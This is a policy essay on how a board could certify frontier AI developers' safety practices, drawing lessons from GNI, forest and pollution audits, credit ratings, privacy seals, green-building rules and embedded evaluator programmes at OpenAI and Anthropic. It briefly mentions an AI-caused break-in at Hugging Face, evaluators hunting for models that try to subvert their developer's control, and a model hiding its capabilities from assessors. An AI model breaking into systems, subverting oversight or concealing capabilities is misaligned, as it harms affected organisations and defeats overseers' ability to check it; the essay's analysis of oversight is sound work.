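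Secrecy makes the record harder to interpret. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that the companies had limited assessors' access to information, partly by invoking attorney-client privilege. GNI defends confidentiality by arguing, probably correctly, that companies will discuss sensitive government requests only in private. It also admits that its board cannot check whether a company with billions of users handled every government request properly.

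The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI from the start, resigned on 10 October 2013 after revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. EFF (2013) wrote in its resignation letter that it had benefited from sharing knowledge with the companies, but no longer felt able to sign joint statements now that it knew they could not share crucial information about what the government was doing. It also doubted that even independent audits would uncover weaknesses that governments had created in secret. Three months later, GNI published favourable findings on Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

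EFF complained mainly about government secrecy, which even a company acting in good faith could not have overcome. A readiness board could face the same problem, complicated further by governments holding seats on it. A government member might know from classified tests that a model was dangerous but be unable to tell the scientists on the board. The board should at least require members to declare when they are voting on evidence that other members cannot see.

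New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left GNI in 2016 for a different reason. Labowitz and Posner (2016) argued in their resignation letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, that GNI lacked the resources, staff and governance structures it needed, and that it was too early to agree terms for admitting telecom companies. Both departures show a limit on what outside members can do. If they resign, they withdraw their good name, but the board loses a critic and the companies keep their seats.

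### Separating the rules from the cases

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for well-managed forests and lets certified producers put its label on wood and paper. Its members belong to three chambers, which represent economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, and within each chamber members from the global North and the global South have equal weight. Because each chamber's share is fixed, timber companies can't outvote everyone else by signing up more members.

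FSC members vote on the rules, but separate certification bodies inspect forests and grant, suspend or withdraw certificates. Another organisation accredits those bodies. A timber company's representative therefore never votes on whether a competitor should lose its certificate. This avoids a risk with a mixed board, where one developer might be lenient with another and expect the same in return.

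FSC certification has spread to well over 100 million hectares of forest, but Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018. It objected that certification worked unevenly across regions and could not be relied on to protect forests where institutions were weak. Balanced voting can produce a rule that every chamber accepts, but it does not ensure that certification bodies apply the rule strictly in every country.

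A readiness scheme could separate these roles in the same way, with the mixed board writing the criteria and hearing appeals, and a technical body deciding each case. This would help less than it does in forestry, because FSC's rules apply to a great many producers. A frontier scheme might have six applicants, and everyone on the board would know which of them a proposed rule would hurt.

### Proposals for an AI standards body

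In 2024 the Forum on Information and Democracy, an organisation founded by civil society groups, called for a certification system for AI companies inspired by Fair Trade, which relies on shoppers noticing a label. The more recent proposals come from the developers themselves and follow a model from finance.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but Hassabis does not say that they should be a majority. Industry would likely provide most of the funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once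 the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

The proposal would also give the title "Frontier Lab" to any developer whose model reached certain scores on the body's benchmarks, and Hassabis expects the title to carry significant prestige. But a company would earn it by building a powerful model, whether or not the model was safe. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research, but a developer that ignored this advice would keep the title. For prestige to enforce safety commitments, the title would have to depend on keeping them, as a readiness certificate would.

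FINRA's power comes from government backing. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, so expulsion can put a broker out of business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. A voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor government oversight, so a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

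Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a voluntary body of this kind. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on common standards, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026), citing unnamed sources, described a plan to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

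Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and define what developers' voluntary commitments require in practice. It would also set qualifications for auditors, which comes close to accreditation. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. None of these tasks amounts to certifying a developer, and Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. Paul Christiano, who advises a government testing centre, is among those under discussion for scientific adviser. He would bring real expertise, but his seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation is an obvious conflict of interest.

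The three companies have not confirmed claims that SAFA has since launched. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI was still urging other developers to agree on common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors by pausing work on its most capable models in September, and argued that shared rules would let developers be careful without falling behind. The signatories of the White House Accord may reach their 31 December deadline for hiring auditors before SAFA has decided what makes an auditor qualified.

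### Would incumbents write the rules against open models?

A body that three leading developers set up could also protect them from competition. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say over the standards, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. An open model is one whose weights anyone may download. The planned first round of assessments does not include Meta or most open-model developers, but SAFA would set the thresholds that decide who is assessed next. It had not yet decided who could become a member.

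This could easily happen without bad intent under the hypothetical certificate. One of its criteria is that testers must fail to remove the developer's weights. A company that publishes its weights cannot meet it, however careful it is otherwise. An assessment would also be harder for a small company to afford than for Google, even at the same price.

Hassabis answers that the rules would depend on capability. They would apply to all frontier models, open or closed, from any country, and would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. This protects small developers well below the frontier. It does less for open-model developers that reach the frontier, the rivals that incumbents have most reason to fear.

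A stronger reply is that open models carry a risk of their own. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them, and a user can strip out the safeguards. A board has good reason to treat publishing a model's weights as a danger if the model could then be used to break into an ordinary company's network. Applying the same rule to models that can't do anything of the kind only shields closed developers from competition. The dispute is therefore largely about where the board sets the capability threshold, and incumbents gain from a low one.

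Giving an open-model developer one of the three industry seats on the twelve-member board would not settle this, because the developer could object to a low threshold but could not block it. Even under the rule that requires a majority in every group, the other two industry members could outvote it. It would have to persuade members from outside industry, and the board should make that possible by publishing the evidence for each threshold before the vote.

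## Whether the assessor can be trusted

A board with balanced seats, sensible voting rules and honest members can still certify the wrong developer, because its members see only what the assessor shows them. The second premise therefore also requires an assessor that investigates thoroughly and reports what it finds. At GNI, as in many certification schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor.

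### Why assessors go easy on their clients

An assessor that depends on clients' fees wants repeat business. A harsh report may drive the client away, while a lenient one hurts the assessor only if something goes wrong and people trace the failure back to the report. Even without a bribe, the assessor may accept a weak explanation or leave a doubtful matter until next year.

Even a certifier that never lies may have reason to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) shows this with a mathematical model of a profit-seeking certifier that has no competitors. Suppose a developer's safety practices are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the developer and the certifier can know the value.

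- If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Developers worth more than 50 pay it. The others stay away, and buyers value them at their average, which is 25. The certifier collects 25 from half the developers, or 12.50 per developer overall.
- If the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, buyers can assume that a developer without one is worth nothing. Every developer then applies, buyers value each at the average of 50, and the certifier can charge almost 50.

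The certifier earns about four times as much by revealing nothing. When some products are worse than useless, the certifier in Lizzeri's model reveals only whether a product is one of them. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, which is an argument for having several.

But having several certifiers also lets an applicant choose among them. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), a product's owner goes to the friendliest certifier whose approval would still convince buyers. A friendly certifier is enough if buyers already think well of the product, but the owner of a doubtful product needs a strict one and has to make more concessions to buyers. Shopping around is fairly harmless in this model because buyers know how strict each certifier is. But a hospital choosing a chatbot would struggle to tell whether an auditor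 spent its three weeks asking hard questions.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the danger of trusting a certificate without knowing how strictly the certifier awards it. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank refused the top grade, AAA, would take the package to a more compliant agency. Neither competition among the agencies nor government approval of them kept the grades accurate. An agency that turned business away lost market share at once, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival.

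### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that the hiring arrangement itself causes leniency comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

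About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

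Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

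Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the new auditors just happened to visit cleaner plants. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the same plants received nearly all of them at once. It also took place under a regulator that could punish a plant for its readings, so honest audits gave the regulator information it could act on. A voluntary certificate would need to be backed by some other penalty.

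### The TRUSTe seal

A weak check can leave buyers worse off than no check. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display if they met its rules. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared TRUSTe's certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for spam, spyware and similar abuses. About 5.4% of the certified sites were rated untrustworthy, against 2.5% of all the sites tested. A US regulator later took action against TRUSTe for skipping annual checks.

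The seal attracted sites that were already dishonest, because a well-known bank gains little from a privacy seal, while an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 honest sites and 25 dishonest ones. One in ten honest sites applies for a seal, and one in five dishonest sites does. If the certifier rejects no one, 5 of the 105 certified sites are dishonest, or nearly 5%, compared with about 2% of the uncertified ones. If it rejects four of the five dishonest applicants, only 1% of certified sites are dishonest, and the seal is a useful sign of honesty. Edelman found no such problem with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more strictly.

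SiteAdvisor tested for some abuses that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not cover, so part of the result may be means-ends decoupling. The selection effect would be weaker among frontier developers, because they are few, famous and likely to apply together if buyers ask for the certificate. Some of it would remain, since a developer that has to explain a recent break-in has more to gain from a certificate than one with a clean record.

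### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release is too late, since the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators in this way, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too.

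METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. It took no payment for the work (CNBC, 2026), so the investigators had no fee as a reason to be lenient, but they still depended on OpenAI for access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site, and that two more invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their report still revealed how large the incident had been, but that doesn't show that six days are enough.

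These evaluators are much smaller than the companies they assess. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. According to CNBC, it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 in a year. AVERI, the audit institute founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff. Some of that money came from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Donations reduce the need for fees, but donors have interests too, so a developer could reasonably ask who funds its assessor and what findings those funders hope for.

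Anthropic set out its arrangements for independent evaluators on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires them to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

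METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled funding system and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

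OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within it. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote, cited by Mother Jones, that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

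Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping a developer find faults in its models is useful, but a board would need a separate assessor to judge whether the developer had fixed them.

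The rules on talking to staff matter most for Potemkin attributes, which can be seen only from inside a company. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

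Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals because a conclusion is unfavourable. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend in May. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. As at GNI, the board would know something was missing but would not learn about the monitor.

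### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it cited a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

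The researchers call the stated reason for their dismissal a pretext. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

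Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers may not know everything the company found. A developer does need rules about who may share what, because a thief could also steal its secrets from an evaluator's laptop.

The dismissals may affect assessments whatever the reason for them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an engineer who doubts a safeguard now has to weigh speaking up against the risk of losing her job. The hypothetical certificate's rule against retaliation would be hard to apply here because the assessor would have to establish why a company dismissed someone, largely from records that the company controls. The board could at least require a developer to show the assessor, in confidence, its evidence for dismissing any employee who has spoken to the assessor.

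The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the episode to drop METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. Korbak was not reassured. According to Boise State Public Radio, he wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz takes much the same view of the promise, but he welcomes the programme and thinks it may well satisfy the White House Accord.

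### The dispute over an auditor market

Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against safety standards. In most versions, developers choose an IVO and pay it. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this gives an IVO a financial motive to keep its standards low. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it would have reason to examine the developer carefully.

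Scholl doubts that the market can work at all. A government licence did not prevent the rating agencies' failures, and he expects IVOs to apply the minimum rules while competing on speed and price. When auditors fail, the punishment can be slight. A company that audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine. He also questions whether buyers would correct the problem. Someone buying an AI system bears little of the risk that it helps a stranger attack a power grid, and may think a lenient verifier leaves the developer more time for useful features. A house buyer, by contrast, wants a strict fire inspection because the house may burn down with the owner inside.

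Supporters of IVOs reply that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any government agency, and that competition would push them to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the IVO proposal, shares the worry about dependence, and told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. Under his scheme, an IVO that failed to meet the government's safety goals could lose its licence. Fortune (2026) carried the argument that verification could eventually become a profession of its own, drawing expertise out of the AI companies, much as financial audits became an expected sign of a company's credibility.

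The case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed, is evidence both for and against trusting assessors. Andersen's customers deserted it, which shows that an auditor can lose its business by being too lenient. But Andersen knew this could happen and took the risk anyway, and Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Frontier AI has even fewer qualified assessors, so revoking one's licence might leave several developers with nobody to check them.

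In Lerner and Tirole's model, shopping for a certifier does little harm because buyers discount lenient ones. Scholl's most damaging point is that buyers may not do this when other people bear the risk. That is a strong reason not to let developers choose their assessors. Private assessors can still be useful, since the auditors in Gujarat were private and became far more honest when someone other than the firms they audited assigned, paid and checked them.

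Insurance would not remove the need for an assessor either. An insurer needs to know what a developer is doing, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such information. Insurers might still be good clients for an honest assessor, because a flattering report would cost them money.

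### Remedies

The main remedies deal with different weaknesses:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A developer picking a lenient assessor | Few assessors are qualified, and their skills differ |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one developer's fees | Developers may influence whoever runs the fund |
| Re-checks | False or careless findings going unnoticed | A second team can rerun a test more easily than a judgement |
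| Publication rights | A developer hiding an unfavourable finding | Removals of confidential evidence; an assessor's wish to be invited back |
| Rotation | An assessor growing too close to one developer | A new team needs time to learn the company's systems |
| Liability of the assessor | Leniency without cost to the assessor | A small nonprofit could not pay for a large loss |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the most detailed funding proposal. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. By the cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even $10 million could pay for several moderate-assurance audits a year. Koivula and Tlaie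 suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the first money. The Forum should have no say in which assessor is assigned to which developer, or the developers would collectively regain the influence that each had given up.

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy. Auditors there all took similar measurements, so almost any of them could visit any plant. METR, Apollo and Goodfire do different work, and a random draw might send a specialist in models' inner workings to test the locks on a data centre. The board could draw separately for each criterion from the assessors qualified for it, but if only two were qualified, a developer could guess the result. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Gujarat's pay rules partly answer this objection, because auditors earned more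 in the second year if re-checks confirmed their readings. The fund could likewise pay more to assessors whose findings held up, so that they competed on accuracy.

Re-checks should probably come first because they make every other remedy easier to judge. For the hypothetical certificate, a second team could interview some of the same employees and repeat a tenth of the first assessor's capability tests, chosen at random and not disclosed to that assessor in advance. Differences over a test result would be fairly easy to settle, but two honest teams might still disagree about whether a safety officer has real authority. The board should therefore see both views rather than treat every disagreement as an error.

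Koivula and Tlaie want assessors rotated after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation suits an industry with many assessors, which frontier AI does not have yet. If the board changed only half the team each year, the remaining half could explain the developer's systems to the newcomers. Assessors should also have to wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

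Heavy liability could drive away the nonprofits that currently take no fees, leaving the work to large firms that can afford lawyers and have other business with the developers. A narrower rule would hold assessors liable for fraud or gross carelessness, but not for honest mistakes about a model that hid its capabilities.

None of these remedies guarantees an assessor access to a developer's records and staff. Even if METR refuses OpenAI's money, it needs OpenAI's consent to read the company's logs, and a developer can reward a friendly assessor with access as easily as with fees. The board should therefore set the terms of access itself and make them the same for every applicant. If a developer withheld a log or kept an engineer from talking to the assessor, the assessor would report it, and the board would treat the criterion being assessed as failed.

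## Whether buyers reward certified developers

A board with fair rules and an honest assessor achieves little if no developer applies. The third premise is that the certificate earns a developer more than it costs, mainly through extra sales and partly through cheaper insurance or capital.

### When a certificate is worth seeking

A buyer might require bidders to have the certificate, award points for it, or read it along with the rest of the bid and give it whatever weight seems right. A certificate worth 5 points out of 100 would change the result only when the bids were already close. A requirement gives developers by far the strongest reason to apply, but it is also the most demanding option for the buyer, who may have to turn away the best model.

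A developer interested only in profit should seek the certificate if

*R* × *m* × *Δq* > *A* + *S* + *D*

Here *R* is the revenue from contracts at stake while the certificate is valid, *m* is the profit margin, and *Δq* is the increase in the developer's chance of winning those contracts. *A* is the price of the assessment, *S* is the cost of safeguards the developer would not otherwise have, and *D* is the profit it loses through delay.

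Suppose $2 billion of contracts are at stake and the margin is 30%, so winning all of them would bring $600 million in profit. These figures and those in the table are hypothetical.

| Case | Expected extra profit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate improves the chance of winning by 20 points; assessment and safeguards cost $50 million | $120 million | $50 million | Gain of $70 million |
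| The same, but waiting for the assessment delays a model at a cost of $500 million | $120 million | $550 million | Loss of $430 million |
| No delay, but most rivals are certified too, so the improvement is only 5 points | $30 million | $50 million | Loss of $20 million |

In the second case, the contracts would have to be worth more than $9 billion to cover the delay. The assessor's fee hardly matters by comparison, so a board that wants applicants should care more about deciding quickly than about its prices.

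In the third case, the scheme has succeeded and every serious bidder holds the certificate. It no longer gives any of them an advantage, but a developer that loses it may still lose sales. The threat of that loss is enough to enforce commitments if the loss is large. But if losing the certificate would cost a developer $120 million and outsiders punish one breach in four, the expected loss from a breach is only $30 million, too little to stop a developer that could gain $500 million by releasing a model early.

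### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that one buyer's requirement can spread a certificate comes from construction. In the 2000s a number of Californian cities required new municipal buildings, but not private ones, to meet a green-building standard, nearly always LEED. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether private builders in those cities sought LEED certificates more often as well.

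Simcoe and Toffel had data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities that adopted such rules were larger, richer and greener than the others, so their builders might have turned to LEED anyway. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among their registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. For each year that a city's rule had been in force, private builders there registered 2.1 more projects than builders in the matched cities, which Simcoe and Toffel estimated was a 30% increase.

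A second analysis, which followed the cities before and after they adopted a rule, also found an increase, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance. The evidence was stronger for neighbouring cities without a rule, where private registrations rose in both analyses, by about 12% in the first. This makes it less likely that the increase in cities with a rule came simply from officials favouring green projects when they issued building permits.

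Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Builders were reluctant to plan green buildings before local architects and contractors knew how to design them, while architects and contractors were reluctant to train before they saw demand. A city created some of that demand by ordering green buildings for itself. The number of LEED-accredited professionals grew faster in cities with a rule, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The effect on builders was no larger in cities with greener residents, though one might expect it to be if the rules had worked mainly by publicising LEED.

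Frontier AI has a similar deadlock. The few qualified assessors have little reason to train more staff while no buyer asks for a certificate, and buyers can't reasonably require a certificate that nobody is ready to grant. A large government purchase that required a certificate could give assessors a reason to expand, and private buyers could then use the same assessors.

But building was a favourable case for certification, as Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge. Governments paid for about a quarter of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and LEED buildings rented for 3% to 5% more. Certification was also cheap, with fees of less than $3,000 and roughly $30,000 in extra design work and paperwork for a typical project. It did not require builders to delay opening a finished building for months while competitors opened theirs.

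The study also measured how many builders registered for LEED, not whether their buildings used less energy. A purchasing rule can spread a certificate just as well when its criteria are weak. Simcoe and Toffel warn that governments may lock a market into a standard that companies wrote to head off stricter regulation. An agency would run this risk if it adopted a standard from the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

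### Private security firms

The International Code of Conduct Association, founded in Geneva in 2013, resembles the proposed readiness board more closely. It oversees private security firms, such as those that guard embassies and convoys, and divides its board equally among companies, governments and civil society. Several governments and international bodies use their purchasing power to support it. The US State Department made membership a condition of its main contracts for protecting diplomats, and under United Nations guidelines, UN bodies should hire armed guards only from firms that have signed the association's code. Swiss law also requires security firms that operate abroad from Switzerland to join the code.

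By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the code, which cost them very little. When the association opened that month, with fees and outside monitoring, 135 companies joined as founding members. Membership has since stayed far below 708. A firm must join to guard American diplomats, but one whose clients never ask about the code can avoid the fees. Requirements differ even within the US government, where the Defense Department instead required its security contractors to follow a technical management standard.

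Good evidence on the firms' conduct is lacking. Abuses by guards often happen in places where few outsiders can investigate, and an association with a working complaints procedure may record more abuses than one without. The firms that joined may also have been more careful to begin with. The case therefore supports the view that buyers can make firms join a scheme, but it does not show whether the firms then behave better.

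AI developers might respond as the 708 signatories did. If buyers accept a signed promise, few developers will pay for a certificate, and if two agencies accept different certificates, developers will probably prefer the cheaper one.

### What local governments do with vendors' documents

Many local governments in the United States already ask AI vendors to describe their own products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Vendors usually have to complete one before joining the coalition or selling to its members. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

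Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 receiving the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the reported results came from a public test that a buyer could repeat.

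The vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition puts completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, so vendors use them as advertising and worry that competitors will read them. Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and do not know how that company trained it. A readiness certificate could help with both problems. An assessor can read confidential material without publishing it, and a city that buys a permit chatbot could check whether the underlying model's developer was certified, even if the chatbot's vendor did not know how the model was trained.

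Some buyers want such a shortcut. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls, such as those for security. No comparable certificate covers how an AI model behaves, so agencies must judge the vendor's claims themselves, often without the necessary expertise. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone.

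Other buyers may not care. One interviewee, a finance specialist at a city, wanted to hear only how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked. A readiness certificate would not provide that information. The study did not measure whether a good FactSheet helped a vendor win a contract, and its interviewees came largely from the coalition's own circles, where interest in safety is probably higher than elsewhere.

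### What buyers of AI ask for now

Federal purchasing rules give developers little reason to seek a certificate of safety practices. Cloud services generally need authorisation under FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks their security. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in contracts for large language models, and to obtain basic documents about the models from vendors. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the product.

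Under guidelines issued in 2024, California asks bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell, and state departments assess its risks before they buy. This process is more like the FactSheet than a certificate, because the vendor provides much of the information and each department makes its own judgement.

Large corporate customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, a certificate for information security, and a promise that the developer will not train models on their data. These demands protect the customer. A bank has reason to care whether a chatbot leaks its clients' records, but a break-in at another company does the bank little harm, so Scholl's doubt about buyers applies here too.

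None of these buyers asks whether a developer keeps its safety commitments. Until some do, a certificate's effect on the developer's chance of winning a contract, *Δq*, will be close to zero for most contracts. But FedRAMP shows that a developer will go through a demanding assessment when a valuable customer insists on it.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on the military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic already held the approvals the department normally asks of its suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, as well as FedRAMP High authorisation. In July 2025, when its terms already included both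 limits, it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but continued to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI made possible. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

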